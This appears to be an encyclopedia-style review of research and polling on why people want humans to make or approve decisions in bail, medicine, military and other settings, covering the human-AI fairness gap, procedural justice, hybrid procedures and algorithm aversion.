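# Public demand for a human decision-maker as a source of legitimacy

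## What does it mean to say that a human makes a decision legitimate?

The demand for a human decision-maker is the widely held view that some decisions should take effect only if a human has made or approved them. People express it about prison sentences, medical treatment, moral dilemmas and the use of lethal force, and many hold it even when a machine would reach the same decision. Psychologists study how common the view is and what causes it, while lawyers and philosophers ask whether it is correct. The issue is practical because software already recommends decisions in courts, hospitals and government offices, often with a human making the final decision.

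*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) includes a short story about a bail decision. John Smith is 25 and his family's sole breadwinner. Police find four pounds of marijuana in the trunk of his car, and he faces up to five years in prison. He asks for bail, which is release before trial in exchange for a sum of money that the court returns when the trial is over. Under the law in the story, a court may refuse bail mainly because he might flee or commit further offences before his trial. The court refuses, and he waits in jail for his trial.

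Some participants read that a judge had refused Smith, others that an algorithm had. In both versions the decision-maker already has the same information about his background and previous convictions, and can predict both risks "to a very high degree of accuracy". Smith is therefore refused on the same grounds in both cases and, as far as the text shows, with the same chance of a mistake.

A judge and an algorithm can still differ in many ways. A judge holds a public office, with rules about who may hold it and how to remove someone who abuses it. A judge can also feel ashamed of a bad decision. In the versions with a hearing, the litigant speaks either to a person or to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm. Readers also make their own assumptions, such as that a judge would notice something odd about the case, or that an algorithm would treat Smith exactly as it treated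 the last hundred defendants. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair than the judge's, by just over half a point on a seven-point scale. Researchers call such a difference, with all else held equal, a human-AI fairness gap.

### Two senses of legitimacy

The claim that only a judge may legitimately jail Smith is about right and wrong. A sociologist who says that judges have legitimacy and algorithms lack it may only be describing what the public thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second usage to Max Weber, who held that every system of authority depends on the people under it believing in it. They may do so because it is old, because they have faith in the ruler, or because they trust its legality. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they ought to accept its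 decisions.

Normative legitimacy is the entitlement itself, whether or not anyone believes it exists. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. For John Rawls, it is primarily about whether coercive power is justified. Joseph Raz ties it to a right to rule, which a government may lack even if it claims that right and people obey. Jailing a man before his trial is clearly a use of coercive power, so the bail case raises the question of legitimacy on either account.

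Public acceptance and the right to decide can exist separately. A town may revere a judge who takes bribes. The public might also reject an algorithm that has as much right to decide as a judge, though philosophers dispute whether a machine can have such a right. A survey can therefore establish that people would resist a machine's decisions, but not whether the machine has the right to make them. Chen and colleagues treat that resistance as a reason to keep human judges, though not necessarily a decisive one.

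The political theorist David Beetham proposed a test between the two. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing that it is legitimate. Suppose the public accepts a judge's order because it believes that judges weigh every case, but this judge signed a printout without reading it. The public does accept the order, but the order lacks justification by the public's own standards, because the judge did not weigh the case.

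Perceived legitimacy also differs from trust, accuracy and satisfaction with the outcome, although they usually occur together. Trust is an expectation that someone or something will perform well. A driver may trust her navigation software completely but deny that it could ever have the authority to order her off the road. Accuracy is how often a decision-maker gets the answer right, where there is a right answer. A private detective with a perfect record still has no power to sentence anyone. Satisfaction with the outcome depends heavily on who won, but a losing party may hate the result and still accept that the court was entitled to reach it.

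Chen and colleagues measured some of these separately. They asked participants about their trust in legal authorities before the story, and afterwards how fair the procedure was and how often, on a scale from 0 to 100, the decision-maker would be correct. They did not ask whether the judge or the algorithm was entitled to decide. They measured procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached, as distinct from its outcome. Linking procedural fairness to legitimacy requires an older body of research.

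### Why a fair process makes losing easier to accept

Psychologists first explained people's reactions to a decision by how fair they found the outcome. A second wave of research added the fairness of the procedure, as *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) recounts. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this second wave in the 1970s with studies of trials. They distinguished process control, a party's chance to present evidence, from decision control, a say over the final result. In 1975 they hypothesized that litigants' satisfaction depends on how fair they think the process was, independently of the result. They thought litigants wanted a voice because it might help them win.

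Gerald Leventhal added a longer list of criteria for fair procedures in 1980. On his account, a fair procedure treats like cases alike (consistency), keeps out favouritism (bias suppression), and reaches high-quality decisions (accuracy). It also gives people a way to correct errors, lets the people affected take part, and meets ordinary moral standards.

E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler then changed the explanation of why voice matters. People often find a procedure fairer when they can speak, even if what they say has little influence on the decision. In Lind and Tyler's view, the chance to speak acknowledges a person as a member of the community with a point of view. The hearing has to be genuine, since people who suspect a sham do not feel respected by it. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a later review by Tyler and a co-author, divides the field into how the authority decides (voice and neutrality)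 and how it treats people (trust and respect).

The best-known finding of this research is that people accept an unfavourable outcome more readily when the process seems fair to them. In *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* (1984), Tyler used interviews with defendants in traffic and misdemeanour court and found that, after he accounted for perceived fairness, the result of the case explained nothing more about their attitudes to judges and courts. MacCoun (2005) reviewed some thirty years of this research in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and found that the concern with process held across research methods and cultures.

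For *What Is Procedural Justice* (1988), Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and analysed the answers of 652 who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. After he accounted for how favourable the outcome and treatment were, judgments of fairness explained on average a further 24 percent of the variation in people's satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities. When he accounted for fairness first, favourability added about 1 percent. The fairness judgments cover both outcome and procedure, which correlate strongly (about 0.61), so the 24 percent cannot all be attributed to procedure. Each person was also interviewed only once, and those who came away pleased may have remembered the process as fair for that reason.

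None of these criteria mentions a human being, and the researchers had no need to mention one, because every judge and police officer they asked about was human. A machine might do rather well on some of them. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might look more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over part of the judges' work, since an unbiased program would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth. But consistency, the leading criterion in earlier studies, is not among the seven that Tyler's Chicago respondents weighed independently. Those seven include the authorities' honesty and how hard they tried to be fair, and it is not obvious what it would mean for an algorithm to try.

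A later article, *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, reports that finding the truth contributes somewhat to the public's acceptance of courts, but fair procedure has a stronger direct influence, mostly through whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people. If the same holds for machines, which is an empirical question, an algorithm could match a judge on every measure of error and still gain less public acceptance.

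People may feel fairly treated when they are not. Chen and colleagues concede that someone could design a machine court to exploit this, by holding long hearings that never change the result or giving soothing but false explanations.

### Four ways to divide the work

Courts can use a judge and an algorithm together, and rarely have to choose between them. In the United States, judges setting bail already consult risk assessment tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hybrid procedure, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final authority. The sign-off is the human's formal approval, without which the recommendation has no effect. An override is a decision to depart from the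 recommendation.

Hybrid procedures vary widely in what the human does. One judge reads Smith's file, forms a view and compares it with the algorithm's, while another has only ninety seconds before signing off on the algorithm's decision. The second is nominal sign-off, meaning approval with little or no independent examination of the case. Counting it separately leaves four arrangements to compare.

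| Arrangement | Who works through Smith's case | Who could stop a mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The judge | The judge |
| Hybrid procedure with real scrutiny | The algorithm, then the judge | The judge, by an override |
| Hybrid procedure with nominal sign-off | The algorithm | On paper the judge, in practice hardly anyone |
| Machine alone | The algorithm | Nobody, before the refusal takes effect |

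Experimenters have used much the same scheme. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared decisions by a human, an algorithm, a human informed by an algorithm, and a human who mostly relies on one, in scenarios about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. An early version of the 2026 court study, described in NJB's seminar notice *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief when no algorithm took part. This is useful because a judge working alone can also be careless, and people may object more to haste than to software.

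The two hybrid arrangements look alike from outside because both produce a signed order. Counting overrides does not distinguish them with any certainty either, since a careful judge who reviews the output of a very good algorithm will seldom find anything to change.

### What the experiments can and cannot isolate

Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from vignette experiments, in which each participant reads a short case and the experimenter randomly varies one or more of its features. In the larger of their two studies, in March 2021, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,086 Americans to read one of eight versions of the bail story. The versions differed in whether a judge or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether Smith could follow the reasoning. Because assignment was random, the groups should resemble each other in politics, age, experience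 of the courts and everything else. Apart from sampling error, any difference in average ratings between those who read about the judge and those who read about the algorithm must come from the change of decision-maker.

However, participants may not believe what the experimenter tells them. Although the story gave the judge and the algorithm the same high accuracy, participants estimated that the algorithm was less accurate. Part of the fairness gap in such a study may therefore come from doubt about whether the machine works. This matters for algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement over a machine's when the machine's is as good or better. A person who prefers the human because they think the machine is worse may be mistaken about the machine, but has no objection to machines as such.

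A mediation analysis tries to separate the two by testing whether one variable's effect on another runs through a third, the mediator. Let Y(t, m) be the fairness rating that a participant would give if the decision-maker were t (0 for the judge, 1 for the algorithm) and she put its accuracy at m. Let M(t) be the accuracy that she would in fact ascribe to it. The effect on her of replacing the judge with the algorithm then splits in two:

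Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The first bracket is the mediated effect, in which the decision-maker is always the algorithm and only the belief about accuracy changes. The second is the direct effect, which holds that belief at the level it would have for a judge and changes only the decision-maker. If perceived accuracy explained the whole effect, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would also find them equally fair. In the bail study, the total effect was −0.594 points, of which −0.174, or 29 percent, was mediated by perceived accuracy.

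The analysis depends on Y(1, M(0)), the rating someone would give the algorithm if she thought it as accurate as she would have thought the judge. Researchers can't observe this rating, so they infer it by assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both the belief about accuracy and the rating. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, which plausibly affects both, but they describe the assumption as strong and impossible to verify. For example, a participant who simply dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it lower on both fairness and accuracy. Her doubts about accuracy would then appear to explain her low fairness rating, even though her dislike caused both. Percentages from mediation analyses are therefore best treated as clues to people's reasons.

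Vignette studies also provide little evidence about behaviour. Participants judge decisions about other people, such as a refusal of bail, and cannot appeal, disobey or vote out the official who bought the software. Earlier research gives some grounds for thinking that perceived fairness affects conduct, since people who think the law is fair are more inclined to obey it, but perceived fairness is linked less closely to conduct than to attitudes. *Procedural Justice* (1996), a study of regulated organisations, found that chief executives' satisfaction with the regulator was more closely related to their views of procedure than to the regulatory outcomes. But of the aspects of procedure it measured, only the executives' sense of control over the process was associated with a change in compliance.

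These limits bear on the central question of whether a human in an automated procedure makes its decisions more accurate, more acceptable, or both. To measure accuracy, researchers have to count errors in comparable cases with and without her. Measuring acceptance means asking the people who live with the decisions or, better, observing what they do. A judge may catch the algorithm's mistakes and add nothing to public confidence if no one knows she does it, or she may catch none and still add a great deal. Chen and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight may legitimise a flawed algorithm.

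## Who wants a human to decide, and for which decisions?

Pollsters usually ask a blunter question than the bail experiments used. They ask whether a machine should make a certain kind of decision at all, and often offer a human reviewer as one of the answers, so polls are weak evidence about causes. But they cover many more kinds of decision than the experiments do, and the better ones randomly sample a whole country's adults.

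### Medical decisions

The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. Respondents said whether they were open to AI doing each of eight tasks on its own, open to it only if a human does a final review, or not open to it. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of people open to AI in either form who insist on the review.

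| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with a final human review (%) | Not open to AI (%) | Insist on review, among those open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 | 67 |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 | 60 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 | 76 |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 23 | 81 |
| Analyzing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 | 91 |
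| Explaining lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 | 87 |
| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 | 94 |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 | 88 |

Only 3 percent of respondents would let AI make a diagnosis alone. Another 47 percent would accept an AI diagnosis only if a human gave it a final review. The first group would presumably accept a review too, which brings acceptance with review to 50 percent. For insurance claims, the same step raises acceptance from 5 to 43 percent.

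Almost as many people want a human involved in insurance decisions as in diagnoses. The smaller step for insurance leaves out the people who refuse AI altogether, who are more numerous there and also want a human to decide. When they are included, 88 percent would not accept a diagnosis from AI alone and 84 percent would not accept an insurance decision from it. Only about half of these people would be satisfied by a human's approval, and the rest want AI kept out.

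Similar shares of people want human review of AI in scheduling (44 percent) and diagnosis (47 percent). But acceptance of AI alone drops from 29 percent for scheduling to 3 percent for diagnosis, while refusal of any AI rises from 18 percent to 41. Higher stakes probably move some people from accepting AI alone to wanting a review, and others from wanting a review to wanting no AI, though the published totals do not show how individuals' answers changed.

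Pew did not tell respondents what a final review involves, which could mean anything from a doctor studying the scan for ten minutes to a nominal sign-off. A British poll gave respondents more specific roles for the doctor to choose from. For the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the polling firm J.L. Partners surveyed 1,021 adults in December 2024. When asked who should read scans, 39 percent wanted the radiologist to examine them with AI as an assistant, and 36 percent wanted AI to work independently, with a doctor checking its results afterwards. Another 13 percent preferred doctors to work without AI, and 5 percent would let AI work without a radiologist's input.

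Three quarters of the British sample accepted a hybrid procedure, but they were split over who should do the reading. A hospital could move from the first arrangement to the second, keep all its radiologists, and still disappoint the largest group. Respondents also seem to have considered the danger that doctors would approve AI decisions in name only. Of the arguments against AI that the pollsters listed, respondents were most often concerned that AI might get a diagnosis or treatment wrong and doctors would follow it blindly.

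All of these answers could reflect doubts about whether the machine works. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tried to remove those doubts. Its interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults in March and asked them to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81 percent wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone.

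Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust in AI. That goes too far for the 81 percent, because the interviewer told them that the tool is more accurate than a human, but not that it is more accurate than a human and a tool working together. They could reasonably think that two readers would catch more than one. This explanation fits the 14 percent less well, because they chose the less accurate reader. They fit the definition of algorithm aversion, unless they did not believe what they were told, as many participants in the bail study did not.

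Pew's survey contains another hint that concerns about accuracy only partly explain why people want a human reviewer. While 24 percent of respondents thought AI would make diagnoses less accurate and 29 percent thought it would make them more accurate, far more than 24 percent reject an unreviewed AI diagnosis. However, 31 percent were not sure how AI would affect accuracy, and asking for a reviewer is a sensible precaution for them. Respondents were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patient and doctor, which 47 percent expected AI to worsen and 10 percent expected it to improve.

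### Courts, jobs, loans and public offices

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the broadest recent survey outside medicine, which asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI at all. For hiring, 34 percent chose a middle option in which AI assists but does not make the final decision, and 26 percent chose it for parole.

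Parole is the closest decision in these polls to the bail case. Risk scores are routine in bail hearings, yet only about a quarter of Americans endorse this kind of assistance for parole. The poll doesn't show whether respondents knew how common such tools are.

Rutgers' earlier survey, *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* (2025), gave much the same result, with between 7 and 9 percent of respondents willing to let AI make the final decision on the same five matters. Quinnipiac found that 80 percent of Americans would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15 percent would be willing. The question didn't mention a human reviewer, so the result doesn't show how many of the 80 percent would accept an AI supervisor if a person reviewed its decisions.

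In April and May 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed support for a "right to a human", meaning a legal right to deal with a person when an organisation uses AI. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support* reports that 79 percent supported this right in medical and mental health care, 76 percent in legal proceedings, 74 percent in education and essential services, and 73 percent in government. Support was also 79 percent for cases in which an AI has decided against the person.

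These figures are high and vary little. Medicine and government differ by only six points, whereas in Pew's survey the share refusing AI runs from 12 percent for translation to 46 percent for insurance claims. One reason may be that supporting a right commits a person to very little. She can be happy for a machine to decide on her benefits and still want to talk to someone if it turns her down. Lee (2026), in *Hate AI support*, describes the demand as one for the option of speaking with a human representative. That representative might have the power to reverse the decision, or might only be able to relay it. The 79 percent should therefore not be read as the share of Americans who want a human to make every medical decision.

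The Johns Hopkins survey is more informative about who holds this view. Lee reports that the demand for human contact was consistent across party lines and among people with a favourable view of AI. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said his team had not expected daily users of AI, and people who view it positively, to want regulation too.

The demand shows little sign of fading as AI systems improve. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42 percent of Americans were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52 percent when the centre first ran the survey in 2024, with weaker systems in use. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Other measures have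 hardly moved. Pew's respondents are about as hopeful about AI's effect on patients' health as they were in 2022. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest has stayed at around 46 percent since late 2024, even as the share who have used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent.

### Which groups differ, and by how much

In Quinnipiac's question about scans, support for using AI alone does not exceed 5 percent in any age group, party, income bracket or level of education, or among either men or women. The groups differ over whether AI should be involved alongside a human.

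The table compares three polls on the four characteristics pollsters most often report. The first and third columns measure favourable views of AI. The second measures the opposite, so a higher figure there means stronger demand for a human.

| Groups compared | Expect AI to improve patients' health, US, June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Want only a human to read scans, even if AI is proven more accurate, US, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Comfortable with AI in healthcare, Britain, December 2024 (Royal College of Radiologists) |
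|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 44% / 31% | 10% / 17% | 45% / 35% |
| Most / least educated | 51% / 28% | 10% / 16% | 52% / 34% |
| Highest / lowest income | 55% / 25% | 8% / 20% | no figure |
| Youngest / oldest | 31% / 42% | 11% / 15% | 56% / 26% |

In all three polls, women are more wary than men, by 7 to 13 points, and people with less education are more wary than people with more, by 6 to 23 points. In both American surveys, the widest gap is by income. The income gap appears in all eight of Pew's healthcare tasks, even minor ones. For example, 86 percent of upper-income adults are open to AI ordering prescription refills, against 59 percent of lower-income adults. Because richer people tend to have more schooling, we cannot tell from these polls how much of the income gap is due to education, or the reverse.

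By contrast, some academic studies have found few or no links between people's demographics and their views on algorithmic fairness. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2020) reviews several studies of fairness, including a 2020 Dutch study by Araujo and colleagues. That study found no significant link between people's age, sex or education and how fair they thought automated decisions were in health, the media and justice. Another, by Albach and Wright in 2021, asked whether it was fair for an algorithm to use particular facts about a person in six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and unemployment aid. They tested 4,536 possible relationships involving sex, race and education and found 21 that were significant, under half of one percent.

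Both kinds of result may be right. People's comfort with AI in their own care probably depends on how well technology has worked for them so far, which varies with money and schooling. Whether it is fair to hold someone's juvenile record against them is a moral question, and graduates have no obvious reason to answer it differently from anyone else.

Age is the least reliable of the usual predictors. In Britain in 2024, comfort with AI in healthcare fell steadily with age, from 56 percent of those under 35 to 26 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the United States, the age pattern reversed between 2022 and 2026. Among Pew's respondents under 30, 44 percent expected AI to improve patients' health in 2022 and 29 percent expected it to do harm. By 2026 the figures were 31 and 45 percent. People aged 65 and over went from an even split to 42 percent expecting improvement and 26 percent expecting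 harm. Resistance to machine decisions therefore may not disappear as older generations do.

The link between party and confidence in AI has been just as unstable. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 it was 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. This reversal has had little effect on the demand for a human. Quinnipiac found that 15 percent of Republicans, 14 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of independents wanted only a human to read their scans. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did find a political difference in 2020, when they asked 329 people about eight facts that a bail algorithm might use, from previous offences to race. Left-leaning respondents thought the algorithm less fair whichever fact it used, although left and right ranked the eight in much the same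 order. Left and right already disagreed about criminal justice, so the difference may have little to do with their views of machines.

The clearest ethnic difference is that Asian Americans are more open to AI involvement in decisions. In Pew Research Center's survey, 65 percent of them were open to AI playing some part in insurance decisions, compared with 45 percent of Hispanic, 40 percent of White and 39 percent of Black adults. Pew's earlier surveys also found more positive views of AI among Asian Americans. The figures are not adjusted for income or education, which may explain some of the 20-point lead over Hispanic adults. Since 2022, the share expecting AI to worsen patients' health has risen by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults.

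Familiarity with AI is associated with the largest differences in opinion, but this evidence also calls for the most caution. In the British poll, 76 percent of people who called themselves very familiar with AI were comfortable with it in healthcare, against 3 percent of those who were not familiar with it at all. The latter group was only 6 percent of the sample, or about 60 people. The Royal College concludes that public education would raise acceptance, but a single survey cannot show whether learning about AI makes people more comfortable with it, because people who like a technology tend to seek it out. The familiar respondents were also younger and better educated.

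People with direct experience of a type of decision can also be more wary of using AI or algorithms in it. Britons with a long-term illness, who see far more of doctors and hospitals, were less comfortable with AI in healthcare (32 percent) than healthy people (41 percent). In the 2020 bail study, people who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair for an algorithm to use a defendant's juvenile record than people who had not. Both findings are associations in single samples, and the second concerns one kind of evidence rather than the whole procedure.

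The British poll gives only partial support for the idea that trust in institutions carries over to the machines they use. It asked whom people trusted with their health data, and hospitals and family doctors each scored +36 (the percentage who trust them at least a fair amount, minus the percentage who trust them less). National government and health technology companies scored −17 and −29, although the report is inconsistent about which score belongs to which. Trust in hospitals was highest among people aged 65 and over, at +49, but this age group was also the least comfortable with AI in healthcare. Perhaps they want to keep their doctors because they trust them. If so, trust in an institution may increase demand for its human staff as well as trust in its software.

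### Why countries are hard to rank

American and British pollsters have asked closely similar questions about only one decision, the reading of scans. Pew Research Center found 6 percent of Americans open to AI reading scans alone, and the Royal College of Radiologists found 5 percent of Britons in favour of it. But 26 percent of Americans wanted no AI, twice the British figure of 13 percent. Going by these two polls, Americans seem much more hostile to AI in this role.

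The Quinnipiac result undermines that conclusion, since only 14 percent of its American respondents wanted a human alone. Quinnipiac had told them that the AI was better at reading scans, which must have won some people over. The polls also offered different answers. In Pew's middle option, the AI analyses the scan and a human reviews it, so someone who wants the radiologist to do the analysis with some help from software may find "not open" the closest fit. The British poll included that arrangement as an option, and it was the most popular answer. The difference between the countries could therefore come entirely from the questionnaires.

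Answers in the British poll also varied with the question format. Respondents rated their comfort with fifteen uses of AI, including analysing scans in real time instead of a human radiologist. About as many were comfortable with that use as were uncomfortable. Yet when the same people had to choose between arrangements, only 5 percent picked AI without a radiologist. Many people evidently tolerate an arrangement they would not choose. If pollsters in one country asked about comfort and those in another asked for a choice, the public in the first country would appear far more willing to give up radiologists.

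Write-ups of poll results introduce further errors. The Royal College says 18 percent of the public support surgery by AI alone and 22 percent support replacing cancer doctors, and The Independent's *British public does not want AI to replace doctors, poll finds* repeats this. Both figures match the answers to a question about what people think AI can currently do, not what they want it to do. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 41 percent of Americans do not want AI to make a diagnosis on its own, but that is the share who did not want it involved even with human review. The share unwilling to let it act alone was 88 percent.

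Surveys that cover many countries can use the same questions everywhere, but the largest recent ones, by Pew and by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, both from 2025, deal mainly with general trust in AI and worry about it. Such attitudes are a poor guide to who people want to make decisions, since a country enthusiastic about AI might insist on human judges as firmly as any other. In the United States, 37 percent of people expect AI to improve patients' health, twelve times the share who would let it make a diagnosis alone. In Britain, an Ipsos poll that The Independent reported alongside the radiologists' figures found that 37 percent saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for the National Health Service, while 20 percent saw it as more of a risk.

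Studies of particular decisions were done in different years and with different methods. In the 2020 Dutch study, people rated algorithms as fairer than humans for high-stakes decisions in health and justice, whereas the 2026 American polls would suggest the opposite. The Dutch may be more favourable to algorithms. The difference could also come from the questions, since the Dutch study compared ratings of fairness and the American polls asked people which arrangement they would accept, or from the six years of news about AI between the Dutch study and the polls. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

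Even a perfectly translated question has to cope with response styles, which are habits of answering that have nothing to do with the subject. People in some places readily agree with whatever the interviewer puts to them, or avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose that in a given country people's real opinion of a machine judge is worth m points, their opinion of a human judge h points, and local habit adds c points to any answer. A survey that asks only about the machine records m + c, and ranks countries partly by their politeness. If it asks about the human as well, it can subtract one answer from the other:

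(h + c) − (m + c) = h − m

The human-AI fairness gap is a better basis for comparison than approval of machines because it cancels out any answering habit that shifts every answer equally. If people use a narrower or wider range of the scale, the size of the gap still changes, but its direction does not.

The subtraction also makes the result depend on the human judge's reputation. Suppose the public in two countries rates an algorithm at 4 on a seven-point scale. In the first country, people rate their judges at 6, and in the second, where bribery is common, they rate them at 4. The gap is two points in the first country and zero in the second. A reader who saw only the gaps might conclude that the second public thinks more highly of algorithms, when it actually thinks less of its judges. The same problem arises with doctors and with officials who decide on benefits. A sound comparison needs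 both ratings, and hardly any of the polls here collected both.

Finally, the results depend on who answers. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers, which in principle gives everyone with a telephone a chance of taking part. The Rutgers and British surveys used online panels, with quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Quotas cannot correct for the fact that people who fill in surveys online are at ease with computers, and such people tend to be more accepting of AI. The distortion is likely to be worse where fewer people are online, because the missing part of the population is larger and tends to be poorer and less educated. A developing country could look keener on machine decisions than a rich one simply because the survey missed the people most likely to object.

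## Do people object to a machine even when the outcome is the same?

Polls don't show whether people object to machines as such or only expect them to decide badly. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, and in several of them participants learned how the decision had turned out.

The participants were American and Canadian adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In most of the studies, they read about either a human or a machine decision-maker and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to make these decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The permissibility rating is the average of the three answers, with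 the last one reversed.

### Driving, parole, surgery and a drone strike

In the driving study, 242 people read that a new car would sometimes face life-and-death decisions. They rated a human driver 4.33 and an autonomous computer program 2.80. In the parole study, 241 people read about either a committee of experts and community representatives or a government supercomputer called CompNet. The committee scored 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. Neither story gave an outcome, so participants could have imagined that the machine would cause more crashes or make worse parole decisions. The parole story also listed the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony among the things to weigh, which put the supercomputer at a disadvantage.

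In the next story, participants knew the outcome. A car has hit a child called Jason and damaged his spinal cord. A new operation could cure him but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. The 240 participants gave the doctor an average rating of 2.81 and the machine 1.91.

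Bigman and Gray later gave 239 other people a version in which Jason recovers. The doctor scored 3.43 and the machine 2.71, so the machine scored slightly lower than the doctor had when Jason died. The gap between doctor and machine was a little smaller than in the earlier story (0.72 points rather than 0.90), but Jason's recovery may not be the reason, because the new version also left out the description of HealthComp as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the doctor as rich in it.

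In a military case, 242 people read about a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The missile misses him and kills four children on their way to school. Colonel Jones, the human officer, scored 2.97, and CompNet, the machine, scored 1.69. The story also contrasted how compassionate the two were, so Bigman and Gray repeated it without the contrast. The scores were 2.77 and 1.65, which suggests that the contrast had little effect.

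They then combined both decision-makers with both outcomes in one study of 485 people. Each participant read one of four stories, in which either the colonel or CompNet ordered a strike that either killed the children or killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Success raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08. Across the two outcomes, the colonel averaged 3.53 and CompNet 1.90.

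This design tests whether the gap between human and machine depends on the outcome. Bigman and Gray found no reliable difference (p = 0.11), but that doesn't show the gap was the same. A rough calculation from their published statistics suggests that the gaps after success and failure differed by about a third of a point, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The average gap was 1.63 points, so the outcome may have changed the aversion somewhat, but success did not come close to eliminating it.

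The human decision-makers, the doctor who lost Jason and the colonel who killed the children, also scored below the scale's midpoint of 3. Participants may have disliked the decision itself, or the idea of anyone making it alone, and disliked it more when a machine decided.

### Does a machine's lack of mind explain the gap?

Bigman and Gray's explanation is based on mind perception, the extent to which people credit something with agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). They proposed that people think moral decisions require both and see machines as lacking them. In the studies that measured these perceptions, participants rated the machines as having moderate agency (2.3 to 2.7 out of 5) and almost no experience (1.1 to 1.3). They rated the humans above 3 on both.

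A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the gap these perceptions accounted for. The table gives the results in points on the permissibility scale, calculated from the published coefficients. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Decision | Gap between human and machine | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
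|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | (−0.32) |
| Drone strike fails | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | (0.22) |
| Drone strike fails, compassion not mentioned | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | (0.16) |
| Drone strike, both outcomes | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | (0.36) | (−0.30) |

When the surgery succeeded, only agency was a significant mediator. Perhaps people care less about a surgeon's feelings when no one has died. But the estimate for experience was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one, so the study does not show that feelings were irrelevant.

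An analysis like this can count against an explanation but, as in the bail study, cannot prove one. If people who credited a decision-maker with more mind had been no more willing to let it decide, that would have been evidence against the theory. But here the beliefs about mind could partly result from approval of the decision. In the study that combined outcomes, participants credited the decision-makers with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although the stories described their abilities in the same way.

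It is also hard to separate the effect of perceived mind from that of the decision-maker. Almost everyone rated the machine close to the minimum for feeling and the human much higher, so one could almost tell from a participant's rating which story she had read. For the failed surgery, the gap left after accounting for perceived mind is no longer significant, but it could be anything from about a third of a point against the machine to a full point in its favour. The result therefore doesn't show that perceived mind fully explains the gap.

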